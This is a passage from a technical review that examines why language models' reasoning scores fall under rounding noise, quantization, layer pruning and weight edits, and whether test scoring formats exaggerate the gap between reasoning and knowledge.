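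The twelve hardware settings in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes (the number of questions the chips process together). These are the standard deviations of the scores across the settings in BF16, in percentage points, and the average standard deviation in answer length per problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Answer length on AIME, tokens |
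|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the reasoning models. They could write up to 32,768 tokens and the ordinary models only 2,048, which limits how much the length of the ordinary models' answers can vary. Ordinary models of this size also solve few AIME problems, so their scores cannot vary much. On MATH-500, where both kinds of model do reasonably well, the gap in the scores is much smaller.

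More precise arithmetic delays the first difference between texts. For the two reasoning models, on five tests of mathematics and programming, the texts first differed 5 to 10 times later in FP16 than in BF16. On MATH-500, the 7B model's answers first differed after an average of 65 tokens in BF16 and 395 in FP16. This roughly matches the flip condition. If margins close to zero are about equally common at every size, FP16's errors, which are one-eighth as large, will flip about one-eighth as many tokens.

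### Why most flips leave the score alone

The 9-point standard deviation on AIME is mostly divergence. If each of the 30 answers were a fair coin toss, repeated independently under each hardware setting, the score would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or 9.1 points. The measured spread is thus about as large as re-rolling the answers could make it, and no setting has to be worse than another to produce it. For a test of 500 problems the same calculation gives 2.2 points, more than any of the four models showed on MATH-500.

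Averaging confirms this. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem instead of taking one greedy answer, the 7B reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across six hardware settings. With 64 answers, it fell to 0.37. If some settings had made the model consistently worse, more samples would not have removed the difference.

Programming shows how much text can change without affecting the result. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems and tests each program a model writes. Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same text in BF16 and FP16 on 26.2% of the problems, but the pass-or-fail result was the same on 97.6%. On the other four problems, the FP16 program passed and the BF16 program failed, though with so few cases that could easily be chance.

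On GSM8K, the same model was less consistent. In a sample of 100 problems, 19 changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems, switched between right and wrong on only 2%. Du and colleagues caution that two models are too few to establish how such changes depend on ability. Plausibly, a model that solves a problem reliably will reach the right answer from either wording, while a model near the limit of its ability may succeed with one wording and fail with the other.

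These changes cancel out because they happen at near-ties, where the model gives both continuations almost the same probability. There is no particular reason to expect the original choice to be better, and rounding isn't biased toward either one. It replaces one reasonable continuation with another, which helps as much as it hurts on average.

Flips cause degradation only if the shifts are large enough to overturn wider margins, where the leading token is usually ahead for a good reason, or if they repeatedly favour tokens that lead to reasoning errors. Otherwise, the number of near-ties in a long answer explains why its text is unstable, but not why the average score falls.

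### Is this chaos?

Some researchers describe the sensitivity of long answers as chaos, a term from the mathematics of systems that evolve by fixed rules. In a chaotic system, the states stay within bounds but a tiny initial difference $\delta(0)$ grows exponentially:

$$|\delta(t)| \approx |\delta(0)|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, a difference grows tenfold every 23 steps. Making the initial difference eight times smaller postpones the separation by only 21 steps.

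Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested this by adding small random vectors to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the input, and comparing the resulting runs. Nearby runs separated in sudden jumps, with less change between jumps. Token flips would produce this pattern, because two runs differ only in their activations and cache until they pick different tokens, after which the distance between them can grow suddenly.

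Jaca and colleagues also calculated how each part of a transformer layer responds to a small change in its input. Attention and the feed-forward network amplify the change. Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, damps it, as do the residual connections, which carry the existing vector past each block. The net effect in a trained model can be quite mild. In TinyLlama, Du and colleagues found that the difference between BF16 and FP16 grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, and never exceeded 1.3% of the vector's size.

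The best evidence for chaos in the strict sense comes from an unusual setup in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). After a fixed prompt, the software fed back the probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings at each step, rather than a single chosen token. The input can then change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the Lyapunov exponent is well defined. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and the strength of a steering vector.

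Rounding errors grew only in the chaotic state. Jones ran loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 repeating ones.

In Jones's formula, the loop's sensitivity is the response of the network's layers multiplied by a factor that depends on how close the choice between tokens is. With only two candidates, this factor is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. At a temperature of 0.1, $p(1-p)/T$ is 2.5 when the tokens' logits are equal and about 0.0005 when they differ by 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the factor vanishes except near ties. The flip condition describes this limit, where a disturbance either changes the token or has no effect on the next input.

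Ordinary text generation does not meet the strict definition. For any finite answer without exact ties between tokens, a small enough perturbation flips no tokens, so the perturbed model writes exactly the same text. Jones also notes that generation with a growing context is a different system from the loop.

Measurements by Yuan and colleagues also suggest that exponential growth is not the main cause. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B reasoning model's answers first diverged after an average of 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16. If exponential growth explained that delay, 32-bit runs, whose rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller than those of FP16, should have diverged after roughly 2,100 tokens. AIME answers run to many thousands of tokens, yet none of the 30 answers diverged in 32-bit arithmetic. "Chaos" therefore fairly describes how 16-bit text behaves in practice, since a disturbance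 too small to notice can change a whole answer, but exponential growth explains this behavior poorly.

Instability also depends on training. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that reason in six hidden vectors before writing any words. The movement from one vector to the next tended to shrink in models trained with a method called CODI, but grew sharply at the third step in models trained with another, COCONUT. Extra supervision during training removed that jump. The paper's main measure compares successive movements within a single run rather than the distance between two runs, so it is only indirect evidence about sensitivity.

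### From flips to wrong answers

Rounding noise changes text without lowering average scores, so evidence of degradation has to come from larger perturbations. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* provides the most detailed evidence. The largest losses occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with weights quantized to 3 bits using AWQ. This method finds the weights with the most influence on a sample of text and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average chain of thought grew from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

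GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers by cause, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. Overthinking errors, in which the model abandons a right answer, rose from 19 to 139. In one example, the model was asked for the largest eight-digit number in base 2. It correctly reached 255, then turned to other possible meanings of "eight-digit" and never finished. The 16-bit model solved the same problem in about 1,100 tokens.

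To see where the two models disagreed, the researchers ran both on the same text and calculated the KL divergence at every position. Divergence tended to be higher where the original model was less certain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between divergence and entropy. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The words with the highest average divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", while digits and mathematical symbols had some of the lowest.

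The correlation fits the second explanation, but some of it follows from the definition of KL divergence. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Suppose a perturbation shifts the margin between two candidates by 0.5. The divergence is about 0.03 if they started level and about 0.001 if they stood at 99 to 1. A perturbation that disturbed every position equally would therefore still produce the largest divergence where the model was least certain. The correlation shows that uncertain positions are exposed. It does not show that quantization does special damage to the parts of the model that handle doubt.

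Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens where entropy was high as where it was low. A small shift at such a point can make the model write "Wait" after a correct result and start a new line of reasoning, when it would otherwise have carried on. The quantized model wrote more of these words. In the 16-bit model's text, the 50 words with the highest divergence appeared about half as often as the 50 with the lowest. After quantization they were slightly more common.

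Causation could also run the other way, with the model writing "Wait" more often because it makes more mistakes. To test this, the researchers chose 50 words of hesitation or redirection and subtracted a fixed amount from their logits at every step, without changing the quantized weights. If the extra hesitation were only a result of other damage, suppressing it should not have helped.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 | 16-bit | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ with penalty |
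|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Average length, tokens | 5,200 | 23,400 | 12,900 |
| Overthinking errors | 19 | 139 | 58 |
| All other errors | 53 | 126 | 136 |

The penalty removed 71 of the 193 errors that quantization had added. It raised the 16-bit model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the large gain was specific to the quantized model. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Raising the logits of the hesitation words instead made chains up to 445% longer and lowered accuracy by as much as 34%, averaged over six quantization settings and five tests.

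This is good evidence that excess hesitation causes some of the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that flips between nearly tied words cause the hesitation, because the penalty works the same way whatever made the hesitation words more likely. The researchers present the link to small margins as an intuition about one kind of failure.

Several details probably make the result look stronger than it is. The researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the best one for each setting, although every strength shortened the chains on average. They told GPT-5 to count a failed chain as overthinking if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, and a chain of 23,400 tokens can contain the right answer by luck. Another control, penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence, made chains up to 41% longer and less accurate. But those tokens included the markers that end the reasoning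 and the answer, and suppressing these markers would lengthen any chain.

The effect also depends heavily on model size and quantization method. With 3-bit AWQ, the 7B model from the same family fell only from 93.2% to 91.2% on MATH-500. With 4-bit AWQ, even the 1.5B model kept 83.0%. Across 28 combinations of model and method, larger losses in accuracy tended to come with larger increases in chain length, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the change in accuracy and the change in length.

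Digits may be stable only in models that can do the arithmetic. Du and colleagues, who worked mainly with TinyLlama, found that digits were eight times over-represented among flipped tokens. TinyLlama solves about 2% of GSM8K problems, so its next digit may often be little better than a guess. In a weak model, close choices can occur inside the calculation, where a flip is much more likely to change the answer than a flip between "So" and "Then".

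Hesitation leaves a large part of the loss unexplained. In the 1.5B model, errors other than overthinking also more than doubled under 3-bit AWQ, from 53 to 126. Even if every overthinking error became a right answer, accuracy would be 74.8%, almost 11 points below the original. 3-bit GPTQ added 50 non-overthinking errors, for a total of 103, but only 20 overthinking errors. Another aggressive method, which rounds weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, raised non-overthinking errors to 104.

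The remaining errors are mostly wrong plans and wrong calculations, and the penalty did not reduce them. Some may have begun with a flip that led the model to a poor approach, but the researchers did not trace them back to individual tokens. Others may come from damage to the model's ability to do arithmetic.

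## The third explanation: reasoning relies on easily damaged layers and weights

The third explanation is that a perturbation breaks a particular skill that reasoning tasks need, such as arithmetic, because that skill depends on a few layers or weights with no backup. If so, scores on MATH-500 would fall even if every problem took a single step. Under the first explanation, scores on one-step problems should barely change. Testing the skill on one-step problems can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

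### Removing one layer at a time

A direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to remove it, so that the residual stream skips it ($h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$), and leave the other layers' weights unchanged. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They tested each version on GSM8K, a stricter edition of the programming test HumanEval, and XSUM, a test of writing short summaries of news articles.

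Removing some layers, including early ones in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama, made little difference. Removing certain others, at depths that varied by model, caused sharp drops on GSM8K and in programming. Summaries mostly stayed as good as before, and got worse only when the model couldn't write properly at all without the missing layer.

Repetitive text can't account for most of these losses, though earlier researchers had mainly blamed it because pruned models often loop. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often four-token sequences recurred and how much the answers resembled one another. Removing layer 2 of Qwen increased repetition and ruined the score, but the text remained largely fluent around other sharp drops in Qwen and Llama. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the text far more repetitive without lowering the score, because the model gave a valid answer before it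 started repeating itself.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared how removing layers affects mathematics and factual recall. Removing the most important layers reduced the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out.

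The critical layers for mathematics were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. They were the same whether the model was the base version or had been tuned to follow instructions, trained on a stronger model's reasoning, or trained by reinforcement learning. Post-training can evidently improve a model's mathematics without changing which layers it depends on.

The damaged models often set up a problem correctly and then miscalculated. One problem was to find how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 calculated 20/8 as 4.

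### Arithmetic without a chain

Those mistakes happened inside written solutions, where earlier text could have contributed. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tested arithmetic at the first answer token. They gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked which digit from 0 to 9 had the highest probability as the next token. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed layers near the middle of Llama, roughly the same layers whose removal hurt GSM8K. The models wrote no intermediate steps, so errors could not multiply from one written step to the next. (Each problem still has two operations, which the model has to combine within its layers.)

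They also compared first-token answers with freely written ones, using a Qwen model with 7 of its 28 layers removed. "Retrained" means the pruned model was trained further on answers from the original model.

| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned and retrained | 74% | 59% |

First-token accuracy fell to 39% of its original level. If accuracy on written answers had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been 31% instead of 22%. So writing out the answer added to the damage, but most of the loss was already present at the first token.

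Research on how models do sums suggests why a single layer can matter so much. *All for One* (2025) reports that when a model answers a sum directly, it calculates the answer late in the network, and only at the last token. The numbers reach that token through a few specific middle layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that models recognize an arithmetic task in early layers but produce the result in late ones. In models that are good at arithmetic, attention moves information and the feed-forward networks combine it. If one of the few layers that carry a number forward is missing, the later layers may not receive the numbers they need.

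Pruning can also damage exact skills other than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues wrote 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket, and asked for the correct bracket. Qwen's accuracy fell from 85% to 40% after pruning, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%.

Their audit of wrong answers on GSM8K, however, shows that removing a quarter of the layers damages much more than exact skills such as arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Errors of logic alone accounted for 67 of the original model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's, while errors of calculation alone rose from 14 to 23. Shrestha and colleagues correctly conclude that calculation causes a larger share of the failures after pruning, but the original model failed only about 11% of the problems and the pruned one about 71%.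 For every 100 problems attempted, purely logical errors rose from about 7 to 47, and errors that involved a miscalculation rose from about 2 to 20. Roughly two-thirds of the additional failures came from faulty reasoning alone.

### How much retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much of the lost performance further training could restore. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but only 63% on tests that require written answers.

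The researchers then tested the pruned models under more favourable conditions, after training all of the models' weights on solutions written by the original models, eight for each GSM8K training problem.

| GSM8K accuracy | Original | Pruned | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally, but 57% of its training solutions were wrong. For Qwen and Llama, 6% and 14% of the training solutions were wrong, so poor training data cannot explain most of their shortfall.

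Llama can score higher than 51.5% after losing this many layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed the same number, then trained the model on its original answers to about 90,000 general prompts, and it scored 60.1% on GSM8K. Training only on solutions to school arithmetic problems may be too narrow to repair such extensive damage.

Much more training may not be enough either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained further on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues tuned it again, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and still did poorly on first-token arithmetic. Its makers got better results with later stages of training that included mathematics and code, so Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible. A pruned model also has fewer layers to calculate with, so slow recovery might reflect the loss of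 depth in general rather than of a particular part.

### Critical layers and the scoring method

Which layers seem critical depends partly on how a test is scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only removing the earliest layers lowered scores much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

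Since the questions were identical, neither their subject nor their difficulty can explain the difference. Some of the layers that seem essential for reasoning may instead be essential for generating answers. This casts some doubt on comparisons between GSM8K, where models write out their working, and multiple-choice tests. Results on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, add to this doubt, since removing any one layer of Llama lowered its accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. The objection applies less to the first-token arithmetic test, which also compares the probabilities of fixed options but still shows large losses when middle layers are removed.

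The fragile part could also be a set of weights scattered through the model. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) rated each weight by its absolute size times the strength of the activations it receives. They selected the highest-rated weights for GSM8K, then excluded any that also rated highly for reading comprehension or general knowledge. In Llama 3.2 1B, setting the selected weights to zero, less than 2% of the model, removed nearly all of its ability on GSM8K. Scores on the other tasks fell about as much as they did after random deletions.

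These weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers, which Christ and colleagues take as evidence that mathematics is not concentrated in a few layers. But their method picks the top-rated weights within each layer separately, which partly guarantees an even spread. Deleting the weights was also less selective than it appears from the scores. In the example they print, the model could no longer write a coherent solution to a GSM8K problem.

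Removing one layer at a time can fail to show that a skill depends on several layers if those layers can compensate for each other. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in calculations by five models. The experiment removed a component linked to the sign from one feed-forward layer at a time. In Llama, removing it from some single layers had a strong effect. In Mistral, removing it from any single layer had almost no effect, but removing it from all the identified layers together had a large effect. The small losses on TriviaQA could have a similar cause, since facts may depend on many layers, none of which is essential on its own.

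### An edit that separates arithmetic from logic

A different kind of intervention gives the best evidence that arithmetic can fail while other reasoning survives. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a model from reciting passages of its training data. They used the curvature of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss (the number training is designed to minimize) rises when the weights move in a given direction from their trained values.

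A direction that many texts rely on has high curvature on average. One that only a few texts rely on may be vital to those texts, but it looks nearly flat when averaged over all of them. Merullo and colleagues expected memorized passages to depend on the flat directions, so they removed these, one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix, they recorded the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in its output.
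2. They averaged the products $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ to get two matrices, $A$ and $G$. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are the main directions of the input, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure the strength of each. The eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ do the same for the gradients.
3. They rewrote $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, one for each pair of directions, with coefficients $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$. The curvature of each piece is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
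4. They ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest until these made up 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top.$$

Suppose the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations. The four pieces then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. The first piece alone reaches 60% of that total, so the edit deletes the other three. The edit can therefore remove most of a matrix while keeping most of its average curvature.

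Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. Afterward, the model recited 3.4% of memorized passages exactly, down from 99.9%. The edit damaged some of its other abilities much more than others.

| Kind of task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the source is in the prompt) | 93–99% |
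| Closed-book questions (the model relies on memory) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant article. On GSM8K, it fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original up to the last sum, 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260.

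Tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, help separate the effect of arithmetic from the effect of the number of steps. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%, and on counting objects from 62.4% to 39.6%. But accuracy on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" through several operations, rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. It stayed at 40.4% on puzzles about the order of five objects, and at about 82% on working out who is lying from a chain of statements. All three scores were well above chance, so they had room to fall. Scores for tracking shuffled objects also held up, but they started near chance and had little room to fall. If the number of steps determined the damage, accuracy on the three logic tasks should have fallen too.

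The one-step results also fit poorly with the idea that errors compound across steps. The mathematics group included SimpleMath, which consists of single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. If each sum kept about 70% of its accuracy, a GSM8K problem with three sums should keep about $0.7^3$, or 34%, but the model kept 66%. Sums within a written solution may be easier, or the model may catch some of its mistakes, but the damage to single sums is enough to explain the loss on GSM8K without compounding.

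### Precise computation or reasoning in general

An edit like this may therefore damage narrow, precise computation rather than reasoning itself. A sum has one right answer, so a slightly wrong result is still wrong. Logic puzzles might draw on patterns that many kinds of text share and that the edit leaves intact. If so, GSM8K and MATH-500 are sensitive mainly because they are full of calculations, and a long chain of reasoning without numbers could survive the same damage.

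Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may be so sensitive at this model size because the model has memorized many sums, or because it calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. Their results don't show which is right. For facts, rarity seems to matter. Among 26 kinds of factual relation, accuracy on common relations such as a country's largest city changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%.

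It is uncertain how far this conclusion extends. The edit is designed to remove rarely used directions, so it will affect specialized skills most, and the detailed results come from one 7-billion-weight model. The edit also reduced closed-book recall along with arithmetic, whereas 4-bit quantization barely changed Llama's MMLU score. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen's layers, most of the new failures were logic errors. The separation between arithmetic and logic is therefore clear for the curvature edit but not for pruning.

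### Whether rounding does the same damage

Evidence from quantization seems to contradict the third explanation. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found that digits were among the tokens that changed least, although they should change a lot if rounding broke arithmetic.

However, even a small change in a digit's probability can do a lot of harm, and the smallest changes can fall on the tokens where errors do the most harm. *ReQAT* (2026), a study of 4-bit floating-point models, confirms that models mostly choose digits and operators with confidence. It also finds that quantization lowers the probability of the leading token at both confident and uncertain positions, so sampling picks a wrong symbol more often. Suppose the probability of the right digit falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, with the rest going to one wrong digit. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but by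 the product formula the chance of getting 100 such digits right falls from 90% to 61%.

Rounding every weight slightly may also damage a model differently than removing a layer does. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compared 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly on recall of facts. The 4-bit model's recall mechanism still worked, but with a weaker signal. When the model got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top five candidates, and it relied on the same layers and positions as the original model. Copying the original's activations into an early layer, at the last token of the subject's name, largely restored the right answer.

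At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and the right answer typically ranked in the thousands. Rounding reversed the sign of more than 30% of the inputs that switch feed-forward neurons on or off, so the model activated the wrong neurons. Supplying the original model's activations at the subject no longer helped, because the later layers could not use them.

Removing a layer resembles the 2-bit case in that a component stops working, although the other layers remain intact. Llama's 34% loss on MATH-500, however, came from 4-bit weights. Removing layers can identify skills that no other layer can take over, but it cannot show that 4-bit rounding breaks those skills. The third explanation could still apply if small rounding errors across the whole model do the most harm to calculations with the least room for error.

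The first-token arithmetic test could check this in quantized models, but it would need many more problems. Spread over 20 steps, Llama's loss on MATH-500 is only about 2% per step. Llama solves about 60% of the first-token problems, so the test would have to detect a drop of about 1.2 percentage points. With 200 problems, the standard error of Llama's score is about 3.5 points, nearly three times that drop.

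## The sceptical explanation: the tests are not comparable

The explanations so far assume that a perturbed model loses more reasoning than knowledge. A sceptic can question this, because researchers usually measure the two differently. On MMLU, the software typically compares the probabilities the model gives to four options, so the model writes nothing. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model must write out a solution and end with the right answer. A damaged model can still get a quarter of the MMLU questions right by guessing, and it can fail a mathematics problem by rambling or never stating an answer. The order in which the scores fall may therefore depend on the format of the tests rather than the abilities they are meant to test.

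The broadest evidence for the usual view comes from *UNICOMP* by von Rad and colleagues, which compares seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. Two of the methods use pruning, three use quantization, and two use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. *UNICOMP* finds that factual knowledge mostly survives compression, while multi-step reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages decline much more. But every test in the knowledge score is multiple choice and scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, whereas the reasoning tests require the model to write its answer.

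### Correcting for guesses

If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)g$, where $g$ is the score from guessing alone. Solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

$$k = \frac{A - g}{1 - g}.$$

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, use this formula to put recall tests, where guessing earns almost nothing, on the same scale as multiple-choice tests, where it earns a quarter or a half. If a perturbation changes accuracy from $A$ to $A'$, chance-corrected retention is

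$$R_c = \frac{A' - g}{A - g}.$$

If a perturbation halves the share of questions a model can answer without guessing, from 60% to 30%, its score on a test with written answers also halves. On a four-option test, random guessing on the remaining questions means the score falls only from 70% to 47.5%. Raw retention is therefore 68%, while $R_c$ gives the correct figure of 50%.

The correction greatly changes one of the most striking results in *UNICOMP*. Wanda is a pruning method that removes the weights with the least influence on a layer's output and leaves the others unchanged. When it removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 61.38% to 40.59%. The model retained 66% of its raw score but only 43% of its score above chance, since $(40.59 - 25)/(61.38 - 25) = 0.43$. Retention on GSM8K was 25%, so the correction reduces the gap between the two tests from 41 percentage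 points to 17.

| Retention, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, raw | MMLU, above chance | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| Minitron-Depth, half the layers removed | 99% | 99% | 39% | 19% |

The same caution applies to studies of layer removal. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tests after losing 20–25% of their layers. If a model starts at 61% on a four-option test and keeps 80% of that accuracy, it scores about 49%. Since guessing would score 25%, the model has kept only about 66% of its above-chance accuracy.

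Guessing can also make reasoning look more robust than it is. After Wanda pruning, Llama's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, a raw retention of 70%. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this retention to the multiple-choice format. But 23.3% is no better than guessing, so the model may have lost all the ability that the test can detect. Their reasoning score for Wanda, 40%, is the average of this 70% and the two 25% figures for mathematics. Their knowledge score is the average of five multiple-choice tests, and correcting each test for chance lowers it from 84% to 72%. When both scores are corrected, the gap between them is at least as wide as before.

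### Log-odds, floors and ceilings

Retention also depends on the starting score. Another way to compare two tests is the change in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{A'}{1-A'} - \ln\frac{A}{1-A},$$

with $k$ in place of $A$ for multiple-choice tests. A fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 30% to 17% give almost the same change (−0.75 and −0.74), although retention is 95% in one case and 57% in the other. This scale suits a simple model of testing in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the difficulty of the question. An equal loss of ability then produces an equal change in log-odds on an easy question and a hard one.

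| Change in log-odds, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, above chance | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | −1.28 | −2.62 | −1.66 |
| GPTQ | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.56 |
| Minitron-Depth | −0.03 | −2.05 | −1.99 |

With Wanda, most of the difference between MMLU and MATH-500 disappears on this scale, but the GSM8K score still falls twice as far as the MMLU score. The choice of scale can change which test appears more damaged, so a claim that one ability fails first is safest when it holds on both scales.

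Neither scale works well near the limits of a test. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and of smaller models trained on its answers. One test, Temporal Sequences, requires working out when a person could have been free, given a timetable and four options. A 70-billion-weight model scored 99.9% before pruning and 97.6% after losing half its weights. Retention was 98%, but errors in 750 answers rose from about 1 to 18. The change in log-odds was −2.9, larger than the −1.8 on AIME, where the score dropped from 65.6% to 23.3%. If the original model had made three errors on Temporal Sequences instead of one, the change there would also have been −1.8, so the difference between the two tests depends on two answers.

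A test can reveal little damage from compression if the model already scored near zero. The 8-billion-weight model in the same study scored zero on MuSiQue, a test of knowledge, even before compression. Quantizing its weights to 3 bits lowered its AIME score from 42.2% to 11.1%, but its MuSiQue score could not fall any further. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 4-billion-weight model whose MuSiQue score stayed at 4% after 4-bit quantization as a sign that quantization spares knowledge, but a score of four questions out of a hundred had little room to fall.

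### Gaps that the correction leaves open

Chance correction cannot explain the results for 4-bit GPTQ. Llama's MMLU score barely moved, so the drop would still be small after correcting for guessing, yet its MATH-500 score fell by a third. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the MATH-500 drop, because the 95% intervals do not overlap (26.3–34.4% before quantization and 16.5–23.5% after).

The MMLU result may understate the loss from quantization, however. On the 400 English questions in Global-MMLU-Lite, a smaller multilingual test of the same kind, the same 4-bit model scored 62.75%, compared with 69.75% before quantization, a drop of about twice the standard error. The size of the gap also varies between models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ preserved 98% of the MMLU score above chance, almost all of the GSM8K score and 96% of the MATH-500 score.

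Minitron-Depth, the retrained model with half of Llama's layers, has a much wider gap. It scored 60.87% on MMLU, almost the same as the original, but its GSM8K score fell from 76.80% to 29.95%. Correcting for guessing cannot close this gap. Retraining may have restored the MMLU score in particular, since the model kept only 72% of its above-chance score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

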